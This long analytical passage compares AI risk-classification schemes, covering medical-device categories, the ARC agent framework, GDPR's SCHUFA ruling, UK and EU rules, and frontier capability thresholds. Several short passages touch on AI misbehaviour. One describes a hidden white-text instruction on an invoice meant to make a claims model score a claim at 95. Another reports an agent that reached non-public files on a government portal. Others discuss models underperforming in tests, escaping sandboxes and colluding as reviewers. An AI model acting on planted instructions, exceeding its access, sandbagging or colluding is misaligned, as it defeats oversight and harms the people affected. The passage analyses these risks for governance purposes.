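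Suppose an insurer in Singapore uses the same language model for automatic payments and refusal letters. The payments have low impact and high reliance, while the letters have higher impact but lower reliance because a handler signs them. Complexity doesn't separate the two uses because the model is the same. Which one ranks higher therefore depends on how the insurer weighs impact against reliance, and two insurers acting in good faith could weigh them differently.

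Rating risk before and after controls can also lead assessors to count human review twice. The handler's signature lowers the reliance rating, and can then lower the rating after controls too. The safest way to avoid this is to rate the letter first as if nobody signed it, then lower the rating only as far as the handler's measured rate of catching errors justifies. This fits IMDRF's advice to categorise before counting controls.

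The initial risk rating also has to leave out any oversight that it will be used to choose, or the reasoning becomes circular. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the risk rating to choose the type of oversight, with people taking an active part in medium-risk and high-risk decisions and only monitoring low-risk ones. If an organisation using a scheme like this rated a system as low-risk because a person approves every output, the low rating would then justify removing that person.

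MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, and that institutions can adopt them in phases. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

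### What an average hides

In the TrustX ARC framework (July 2026), Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (the scale of the potential harm). An agent is in Tier 1, the lowest, if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Any score of 3, or full autonomy, puts it in Tier 3.

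Their illustrative decision-support agent, which only gives advice, scores 1 on eight dimensions, 2 on three and 3 on one. The total is 17 and the average is 1.42, just under the cut-off. But the agent is in Tier 3 because it scores 3 for data sensitivity, since such systems may handle regulated medical or financial data.

Liu and colleagues are right not to rely on the average. An agent could score 3 on both reversibility and blast radius, 2 on one other dimension and 1 on the remaining nine, for an average of 1.42. A scheme based on averages would rank it as low-risk, even though its actions would be irreversible and could affect the public.

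Under ARC's published rules, the average never changes an agent's risk tier. Liu and colleagues include it to separate low from medium risk, but an agent with all 1s always averages 1, and an agent with any 2 or 3 is already in a higher tier.

Using the highest score also has a drawback, because every extra dimension is another way into the top tier. If each of twelve dimensions independently had a one-in-ten chance of scoring 3, the chance of at least one 3 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real scores tend to rise together, which lowers that figure, but four of the seven types of agent in Liu and colleagues' own examples still land in Tier 3, and none in Tier 1. The researchers concede that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and answer that flagging risks early lets developers build in protections. That is a fair reply when protections are easy to add. But reviewers are scarce,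 and a tier that contains most systems doesn't help decide which ones they should review.

ARC would also give the sepsis score the same tier before and after the manager reordered the queue, although that change made the score more dangerous to patients. The score uses regulated patient data, so it would be in Tier 3, the top tier, for privacy reasons even while it was only a number on the chart. Conversely, an agent that advises a doctor on doses from public guidelines, and keeps no memory, could score 1 on nearly everything. It might stay in Tier 1 unless the rater counts the doctor's injection as one of the agent's own irreversible actions.

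The transaction agent example is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues define this type of agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3 on their rubric. Yet they give their example a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems, and it ends up in Tier 2, below the agent that gives advice. They describe the scores as illustrative and acknowledge that raters may interpret the rubric differently. A busy project team could also score a payment system as advisory, as the rubric's designers did here.

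### Who judges influence

Under IMDRF's framework the manufacturer describes the use, and under the FDA's draft the drug company does. Under ARC, whoever fills in the form assigns the rating. All of them may prefer a low rating. MAS proposed a better arrangement, in which a designated control function inside the institution would keep the ratings consistent and have the final word on classification (Security Boulevard, 2026). Such a team has less reason to approve a project too easily, but it still depends on what others tell it. According to Mondaq's summary, MAS had also advised banks to record the approved scope of use for each AI system. Such a scope wouldn't have included the hospital manager's new waiting list.

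Rating software by its intended use has advantages, because the intended use is stated before launch and regulators can hold the manufacturer to it. The manufacturer can't reasonably assign the sepsis score a separate official category for each hospital's use. But each hospital can rate its own use, and only the hospital can see how its waiting list works. The manufacturer's category is a minimum for the hospital's own tier. When the manufacturer's statement covers several healthcare situations, IMDRF assigns the highest category that applies, and the hospital can do the same with its actual uses. If one ward uses the score as background information and the emergency department sorts patients by it, the shared software needs the controls for category III. This internal tier doesn't determine whether the law treats the score as a decision.

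None of the four schemes provides data showing that systems in its higher tiers cause more harm. IMDRF called its 2014 table a "possible framework" and wanted further work before regulators relied on it. ARC's scores describe typical deployments that Liu and colleagues imagined, not systems they had assessed. The logic of influence and consequence is sound, but experts still set the boundaries between tiers by judgement.

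Testing those boundaries would be hard because organisations put stronger controls on higher tiers. If the controls work, category III software might injure fewer patients than category I software, and a simple count of injuries would make the categories look useless or backwards. A fair study would compare systems under similar controls, or count the wrong outputs that reached the last check before a patient or customer.

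An organisation can start with a simpler test by asking several people, including someone who uses the outputs every day, to rate the same outputs separately. If the hospital's software buyer rates the sepsis score as informing care and the triage nurse rates it as driving care, the hospital needs to find out how nurses actually use the score before it can assign a tier.

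## Checking whether the law treats the advice as a decision

A court may still treat the insurance office's claim score as a decision, even if the office labels it "advisory" in every document it keeps. When a machine refuses a claim, the policyholder often has a right to an explanation or a human review, but may lose those rights if a person refuses the claim on the same machine's advice.

Legal tests for telling these situations apart use different criteria. Some depend on how strongly the output shapes the outcome. The UK and California tests depend mainly on what the decision-maker did, while the test in US medical device law depends on whether a clinician could check the reasoning.

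### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

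A narrow reading of Article 22 leaves a gap. If one company calculates a score and a clerk at another signs the refusal, the first can deny making a decision and the second can say that a human made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this gap in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA supplies lenders with a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection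 authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's traits or predict their behaviour. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is low. Because the lender drew "strongly" on the score, the CJEU treated the score itself as an automated decision.

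On this reasoning, a careful loan officer doesn't make the score any less automated. The officer matters only to whether the score itself significantly affects the applicant, which is harder to argue the more often officers depart from the score.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty under the rules on automated decisions to explain the score. OQ would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't have the information to give one.

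The judgment doesn't define how much reliance is "strong", and the CJEU took its account of lending practice from the referring court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusals in "almost all cases" don't by themselves show strong reliance, because many of those applicants might have been refused without the score. Suppose insurance handlers refuse 95 of every 100 claims that get a low score. If they would have refused 93 of them without seeing the score, it changes very little, and the handlers mostly agree with it because the policy excludes the damage. If they would have refused only 60, the score accounts for about 35 refusals. A bank that knows little about an applicant apart from the score is probably closer to the second situation, but the refusal rate alone can't establish that.

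A score that counts as a decision can still be legal. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant provision regulates the use of a score rather than its creation.

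The CJEU dealt with OQ's other problem, the secret weights, in a later case (C-203/22). According to Rijo, it held in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company can't simply refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, and has to submit that claim to the relevant authority or court.

The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text member states were discussing appeared to drop those changes. Article 22 still applied in its original form in October 2026.

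The biggest recent fine was against Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and low ratings. Drivers couldn't earn through the platform while their accounts were blocked. This was an easy case because the Dutch authority based its finding on the complete absence of human intervention. It reveals little about how regulators would treat decisions where a reviewer signs whatever the system proposes. Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

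### The UK asks what the person did

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

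The Act also reverses the default, so organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health information, and a model that reads whole claim files could easily trigger them. If a surveyor's notes mention that the policyholder uses a wheelchair and the model takes this into account, the insurer can't refuse the claim automatically without explicit consent or a substantial public interest ground recognised in law.

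The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the most detailed account of meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have a real impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
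- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every person before the decision takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning. That decision has meaningful human involvement even though an automatic flag prompted it.

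The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process includes no *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. An official who approves every recommendation unread has had that opportunity, so those decisions are not entirely automated. Parliament used different words for everyone else, which supports the ICO's view that ordinary organisations need more human involvement than someone clicking "approve".

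The ICO's criteria aren't final. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported in August that the ICO expected to finish the guidance over the summer, ahead of a statutory code in 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Once the code is in place, courts will have to take it into account. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

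### The AI Act exempts some preparatory work

The EU AI Act classifies the system rather than the individual decision. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI systems intended for these uses are normally high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

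The system also has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises. For a life insurer that sets premiums, they might cover the following tasks:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting incoming documents into fixed categories.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as tidying the wording of an underwriter's report.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions** without replacing the human assessment, such as noticing that one underwriter charges far more than the rest.
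- **A preparatory task**, such as translating medical records before an underwriter reads them.

One major exception is that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a commentator who said this "matters enormously" for recruitment and credit. A tool that scores job applicants on their likely performance can't qualify as preparatory work, even if a manager interviews everyone on the shortlist.

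The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes this assessment itself and has to document it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warn in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that letting companies with a stake in the result measure risk could lead to "risk hacking", in which they choose methods or features that keep their systems out of the high-risk category. Exempt systems are still subject to specific rules under the Act, so Gasiola argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that they form a separate risk level.

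The Commission tries to limit such gaming in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, but authorities should look for that purpose in sales materials and technical documents as well as the terms of service. A vendor can't exclude recruitment in its contract and then advertise the product with recruitment examples. If it presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits, the intended purpose may include high-risk uses.

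Splitting a system into smaller parts shouldn't exempt it either. The exemption doesn't apply if the combined outputs of several systems materially influence a decision about an individual, and Cuatrecasas notes that this includes AI agents. Suppose one agent extracts facts from a medical file, another compares them with past cases and a third suggests a premium. The first agent's work looks procedural on its own, but the provider has to assess the combination. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

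The Commission published the draft in May 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, and the rules for systems on the Annex III list don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company that gives an existing system a new high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

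### Three American tests

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines "high-impact" AI for federal agencies in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, complete an impact assessment, keep monitoring it and ensure human oversight.

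The "a" in "a principal basis" matters because a decision can have more than one. If a disaster agency used the insurance office's score to decide on relief grants, the score could still count as a principal basis even if officers also read the file. AI can also be high-impact when humans oversee it. The memo doesn't define "principal," so agencies have some freedom to understate how much a decision relies on an output. The memo partly addresses this by listing uses that OMB presumes are high-impact and requiring an agency that disagrees to explain why in writing.

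California's privacy regulator takes nearly the opposite approach. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that use it must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules define "substantially replaces" as using an output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

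Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a key factor. That would have been close to the SCHUFA ruling. The regulator dropped the phrase before finalising the rules in July 2025, so a business can rely heavily on a score without triggering the rules, provided a qualified person actually analyses the case. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

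In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions, without analysing medical images or certain signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

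The FDA explains this last condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and tell the user about missing information. The revision is more lenient in one respect. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't plan to enforce its device rules against software that recommends only that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Urgency still counts against the developer, because a user such as a nurse with a full waiting room has little time to work out why a patient's sepsis score is 72.

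The software may still qualify if a doctor could read the explanation but never does, because the condition concerns what the developer intended the doctor to be able to do.

### The tests compared

| Test | Trigger words | Who must show what | Which use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with SCHUFA | "Based solely on automated processing"; a third party "draws strongly" on the output | The organisation controlling the data must show that it complies, including that an exception applies if the decision is automated | Actual |
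| UK Article 22A | "No meaningful human involvement" | The organisation should have records of how a person was involved | Actual, in each case |
| EU AI Act Article 6(3) | "Materially influencing" the outcome; profiling is always high-risk | The provider must document why a listed system is exempt | Intended, judged from all the provider's materials |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | "A principal basis" | The agency must justify leaving out a use that OMB presumes is high-impact | Actual role in the agency's decision |
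| California's rules | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | A business relying on human involvement needs to show that the person could interpret, analyse and change the result | Actual |
| FDA decision-support guidance | "Independently review the basis" | The developer must be able to show that its software meets every condition | Intended |

The last column affects who is likely to notice a problem. The sepsis score's FDA status and IMDRF category may not change when the hospital starts using the score to sort patients. A test based on actual use could catch the new practice, but only if someone inside the hospital reports it or a regulator investigates.

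The triggers also lead to different duties, so an organisation can't assume that meeting the strictest test satisfies the others. Letting a policyholder contest a refusal doesn't fulfil the AI Act's risk management requirements, and a well-documented high-risk system can still make unlawful automated decisions.

### The insurance score under three of them

Suppose the insurance office also sells household policies in Ireland, so it must consider EU and UK law. A well-trained handler reads every file and its score, has full authority to disagree, and still refuses 95 of every 100 claims with a low score.

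**Under the UK test**, these refusals probably aren't automated decisions, because the handler meets the ICO's criteria and their review still counts even if they often agree with the score. The office must also consider the role of profiling. A score for how clearly the policy covers the damage describes the claim rather than the policyholder, so it may not be profiling. It would be if the model also used the policyholder's past claims to predict their honesty.

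Under GDPR Article 22, the answer depends partly on who calculates the score. The insurance office calculates the score and makes the decision, so SCHUFA applies only by analogy. No outside agency is withholding the explanation, and a court might simply ask whether the handler's review was meaningful. But if the office bought the score from a separate agency, as OQ's lender did, the 95% refusal rate would suggest that the agency's score was an automated decision. The handler's careful reading wouldn't necessarily change this. The same refusal could then involve an automated decision in Dublin but not in London, where courts don't have to follow the 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

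**Under the AI Act**, the household claim score isn't high-risk, however strongly handlers rely on it, because the only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. If the office used the model to predict individual applicants' health costs and set their premiums, the system would be high-risk because it profiles people, even if an underwriter reviewed every price. The Act is therefore less strict than Article 22 on the refused kitchen claim and could be stricter than the UK test on the health premium.

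The small-claims payments raise a different problem because no handler sees them. A person set the £200 limit, and the ICO doesn't treat merely applying a human rule as a decision by the system. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. But the claim score involves an evaluation, so paying a claim based on that score is more like a decision by the system.

It is less clear whether paying £80 is *significant*. A payment that benefits the customer can still count, because the general test isn't limited to adverse effects, unlike the UK's separate rules for law enforcement. The ICO says that providing or denying insurance may significantly affect someone's finances. Most people would hardly notice £80, but it would matter to some. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. In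 Ireland, the office could argue that automatic payment is necessary to perform the insurance contract, although a handler could also have paid the claim.

### Whether a signature is enough

A fair objection is that the UK and Californian tests give insurers too much reason to add a human signature. If the signature counts as human involvement, the rules on automated decisions don't cover the refusal, and the policyholder loses the rights those rules provide. Hiring someone to approve letters may be cheaper than improving the model or running an appeals process. The policyholder also can't tell whether the person who signed the letter read the file.

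Evidence of this problem comes from recruitment. Arnold & Porter describes an ICO report which found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several didn't know or acknowledge this. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) adds that many organisations claiming to include human review did so inconsistently or superficially. These are the regulator's conclusions about recruiters, so they don't show how common the problem is among insurers or hospitals.

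Regulators reply that a nominal signature never took those employers outside the rules. According to Rijo, EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The ICO takes the same approach in its criteria and wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected a narrow reading of Article 22, partly because it would make the article easy to circumvent.

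This is a good legal answer, but a regulator still has to find out what happened before each signature. In the Uber case, the Dutch authority found no human involvement. A trained handler with full authority who signs forty letters an hour would be harder to challenge. Most of the ICO's criteria describe conditions that make a good review possible, and none of the six tests depends on how many wrong outputs the reviewer catches.

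OMB's "principal basis" test avoids the problem because having a human reviewer doesn't exempt an output. But someone still has to judge how much the output influenced the decision, and a log of approvals can't show that. The insurance office would be in a stronger position under either approach if it also recorded the score each handler saw, the documents they opened before signing, and what they changed.

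## Deciding what the model's capability should change

The insurance office can trace its outputs, assign their tiers and check the law without considering how capable its model is. The model's developer has to consider capability because it must decide what is safe to release before it knows who will use the model or why. Developers therefore sort models into capability tiers. Capability tiers sometimes conflict with use tiers, so a classifier needs a rule for combining the two.

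### How capability tiers work

To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a disaster that a model might help cause and describes the abilities that would let the model add much to the danger. A model that crosses the threshold needs certain safeguards, whatever customers plan to do with it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so a wrongly refused kitchen claim is far outside its scope. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, they work like this:

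| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model itself for large-scale internal use |
| **Critical** | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

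In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model at the Critical level, which the company had suspected since early August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that in the meantime, partly in response to a separate security incident, the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also kept many of Astra's research tasks stopped until it could move them to more isolated environments. Astra had not yet been released, so a scheme based on customers' use would have had nothing to classify.

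Anthropic's first policy worked similarly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it set capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. A February 2026 rewrite loosened this. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following unilaterally.

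The thresholds in that policy, listed under "Capability or usage threshold", no longer depend only on capability either. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The same model could cross this threshold inside Anthropic, where it might influence how its successors are trained and tested, but stay well below it at the insurance office.

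The EU AI Act uses a cruder measure, training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters falls just under the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴ operations) and just over it if trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10²⁵).

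Those two models might be hard to tell apart in practice. But a provider can calculate compute before training starts, while tests of what the finished model can do have to wait until training ends. The Act also lets providers contest the presumption, and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold, based partly on how many people and businesses use them.

### The case for classifying by use

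The same model can carry very different risks in different settings, and a single risk tier for the whole model hides those differences. Capability mainly affects how often an output is wrong. Whether the output is a summary, a letter or a payment affects how often a wrong output changes the decision and how much harm follows.

Developers accept this argument to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately, and judges that the kinds of misbehaviour it examines are less likely to cause catastrophic harm in external use. Drawing on a meeting of experts, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Risk Tiers* that tiers should reflect who the users are and what surrounds the system, because a capability test alone doesn't estimate harm. The argument still holds, but it is weakest for the dangers that developers worry about most. If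 a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the developer has to plan for the worst user it might have, even if thousands of others are harmless.

Use is also easier for a deployer to observe. The office can look up which system reads the claim score, but it can't test whether its vendor's model could design a weapon. Even the people with the best access disagree about capability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is if two years of progress happen in one and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

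Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November, based on the models it expected to build. A document dated one day earlier said that Anthropic's newest released model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". These statements are compatible because one concerns the company's expected progress and the other a single model. But METR, an outside evaluator with access to private data, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

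The argument from observation holds only for deployers that check how outputs are used. The office could have observed the payments team's use of the claim score from the day it began, but nobody there had done so.

Supporters of use tiers can also argue that an output does no harm until it takes effect. For example, a summary that misstates an exclusion harms nobody if nobody has opened it. This argument fits advice, letters and payments well, but it fits agents poorly because they can do damage while they are still working on the output.

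### Misuse has no flow map

Developers cannot rely on use alone to classify risk. A flow map depends on an organisation that knows where its outputs go and is willing to write it down. A developer with millions of anonymous users has no such map, and the most dangerous users, such as someone trying to make a nerve agent, would lie about their intended use.

A developer that vets its customers still has to assess what its model can do. Anthropic plans to exempt some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests, which is a form of classification by use. But it can't decide what exemptions those users need until it knows which abilities are dangerous.

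The argument matters more if the insurance office puts the model in a chatbot on its website than if only its own staff can reach the model. But outsiders can also reach a back-office model through the documents it reads. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which instructions hidden in outside content take over an AI application. A policyholder could hide an instruction to score the claim at 95 in white text on an invoice. The flow map therefore needs to show who can supply the model's input as well as who reads its output.

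### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was carrying out a health research task and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The portal held non-sensitive statistics such as spending data. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

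OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breach occurred during "internal training and evaluation". Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

This task would have looked harmless on a flow map because its output was a piece of research that presumably stayed within OpenAI's own systems. Even if someone had carefully read the output before using it, the breach would already have happened. A use tier assigned to the final answer doesn't control what the agent does to produce it.

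The breach involved no deployer, so it doesn't show a deployer's use-based scheme failing. It is also awkward for supporters of capability tiers, because OpenAI's framework had been in force for over a year and didn't prevent it. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. It promised to revise the framework to better reflect future models' capabilities and "the environments in which they operate".

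The remaining argument for considering capability is about access. A weak agent's permissions on paper are a fair guide to what it can reach. A strong agent may also exploit flaws in those permissions to reach more, so the classifier has to consider how well they would hold against that particular model. Neither the use tier nor the capability tier contains that information by itself.

### Better advisers and new models

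Advice from a more capable model may be harder to check. If a weak model cites a policy clause that doesn't exist, any handler can find out in a minute. But a handler may need an hour and a lawyer's help to see that a strong model has cited the right clause and misapplied it in three well-argued paragraphs. A strong model may also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

Both worries are plausible, but they don't justify moving every strong model's advice to a stricter tier. A better model also makes fewer mistakes, and its explanations may make the remaining ones easier to find. The office has to measure whether the handler does better or worse overall, because capability tiers measure other things. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company deals with persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations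 of misuse. A vendor's model could therefore become much more persuasive without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

The last objection is that a new model can change the risk while the use stays the same. This is right, since the chance of a wrong output depends on the model, but it is a weaker argument for capability tiers than it seems. Two versions of a model may both fall below every threshold for weapons and hacking and still differ greatly in how they interpret an exclusion for gradual leaks. The office needs to keep a record of model versions and test each new one.

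### Classifying by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels of autonomy, mentioned earlier, offer another basis for classification. They ask what role the user has while the agent works:

- **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent acts on command.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
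- **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
- **Observer:** the agent works alone and the user can only monitor it.

The levels are named for the human's role. At the consultant level the human advises the agent, which is nearly the reverse of an advisory output.

These levels are closer to use tiers than to capability tiers, because a designer can run a strong model at a low level. But they can lead to a different risk rating than use tiers for the same task. Liu and colleagues map the operator and collaborator levels to low risk, the next two to medium and the observer level to high. A handler who asks for a summary of the flooded-kitchen file is an operator, so the task is rated low risk, yet the handler may refuse the claim because of what the summary left out. An agent that renames scanned documents overnight has only an observer,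 so it is rated high risk, though it is unlikely to do anything worse than annoy someone.

The person who relies on the output may also be someone other than the user. A handler can work closely with the agent on a report, then send it to a manager who never sees the underlying file. The handler was active throughout, but the manager still has no way to check the report.

Autonomy levels better describe what happens between outputs, which is where the Medicare breach occurred. An agent might take 300 steps to produce one page. The use tier covers the page, while the autonomy level shows whether anyone had any input into the steps. An organisation using agents should record both, but it shouldn't treat a low autonomy level as proof of safety, since the 695 incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded included every type of failure at low autonomy too.

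### Combining capability and use

The remaining arguments for classifying by capability and by use are mostly compatible because they concern different decisions. Capability should determine which safeguards a model needs wherever it runs and which checks on it are believable, while use should determine how much oversight a particular output gets. A low tier for either one can't remove the requirements set by the other.

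Suppose the insurance office uses a model with Astra's hacking ability to write one-page summaries. The summaries are advisory, but that doesn't justify giving the model an open internet connection. If the office then switches to a small, old model that could never break into anything and lets it approve payments, the payments are automatic and still need limits, testing and a way to stop them.

The vendor is responsible for much of the first job. The office mostly has to control access, and it can reasonably do less if the model has no tools and can only return text. OpenAI describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and the extra monitoring it introduced in August for running Astra applied when the model had tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so disconnecting a tool that nobody needs may be the cheapest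 safeguard.

Deciding which checks to trust is harder, because every check relies on some limit to what the model can do, and a stronger model may not have that limit.

| Check | What it relies on | What to do if a stronger model makes this doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | The model does its best in the test | Assume a higher level of ability than the test showed |
| Sandbox (an isolated computing environment) | The model can't find a way out | Add barriers, so that one breach doesn't open the whole network |
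| A second model as reviewer | It doesn't share the first model's errors or cooperate with it | Use a different model and have people check a sample |
| Human approval | The reviewer can recognise a wrong output | Give the reviewer separate evidence and measure the catch rate again |

If a model might deliberately underperform in a test, OpenAI's framework calls for a method that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. Caputo and colleagues make the more general point that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it. A failed attempt to break out of a sandbox is therefore weaker evidence about the model's ability than a successful one.

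### An upgrade that leaves the map unchanged

Suppose the insurance office's vendor replaces its model with a better one. The same handlers sign the same letters, and nobody edits the flow map.

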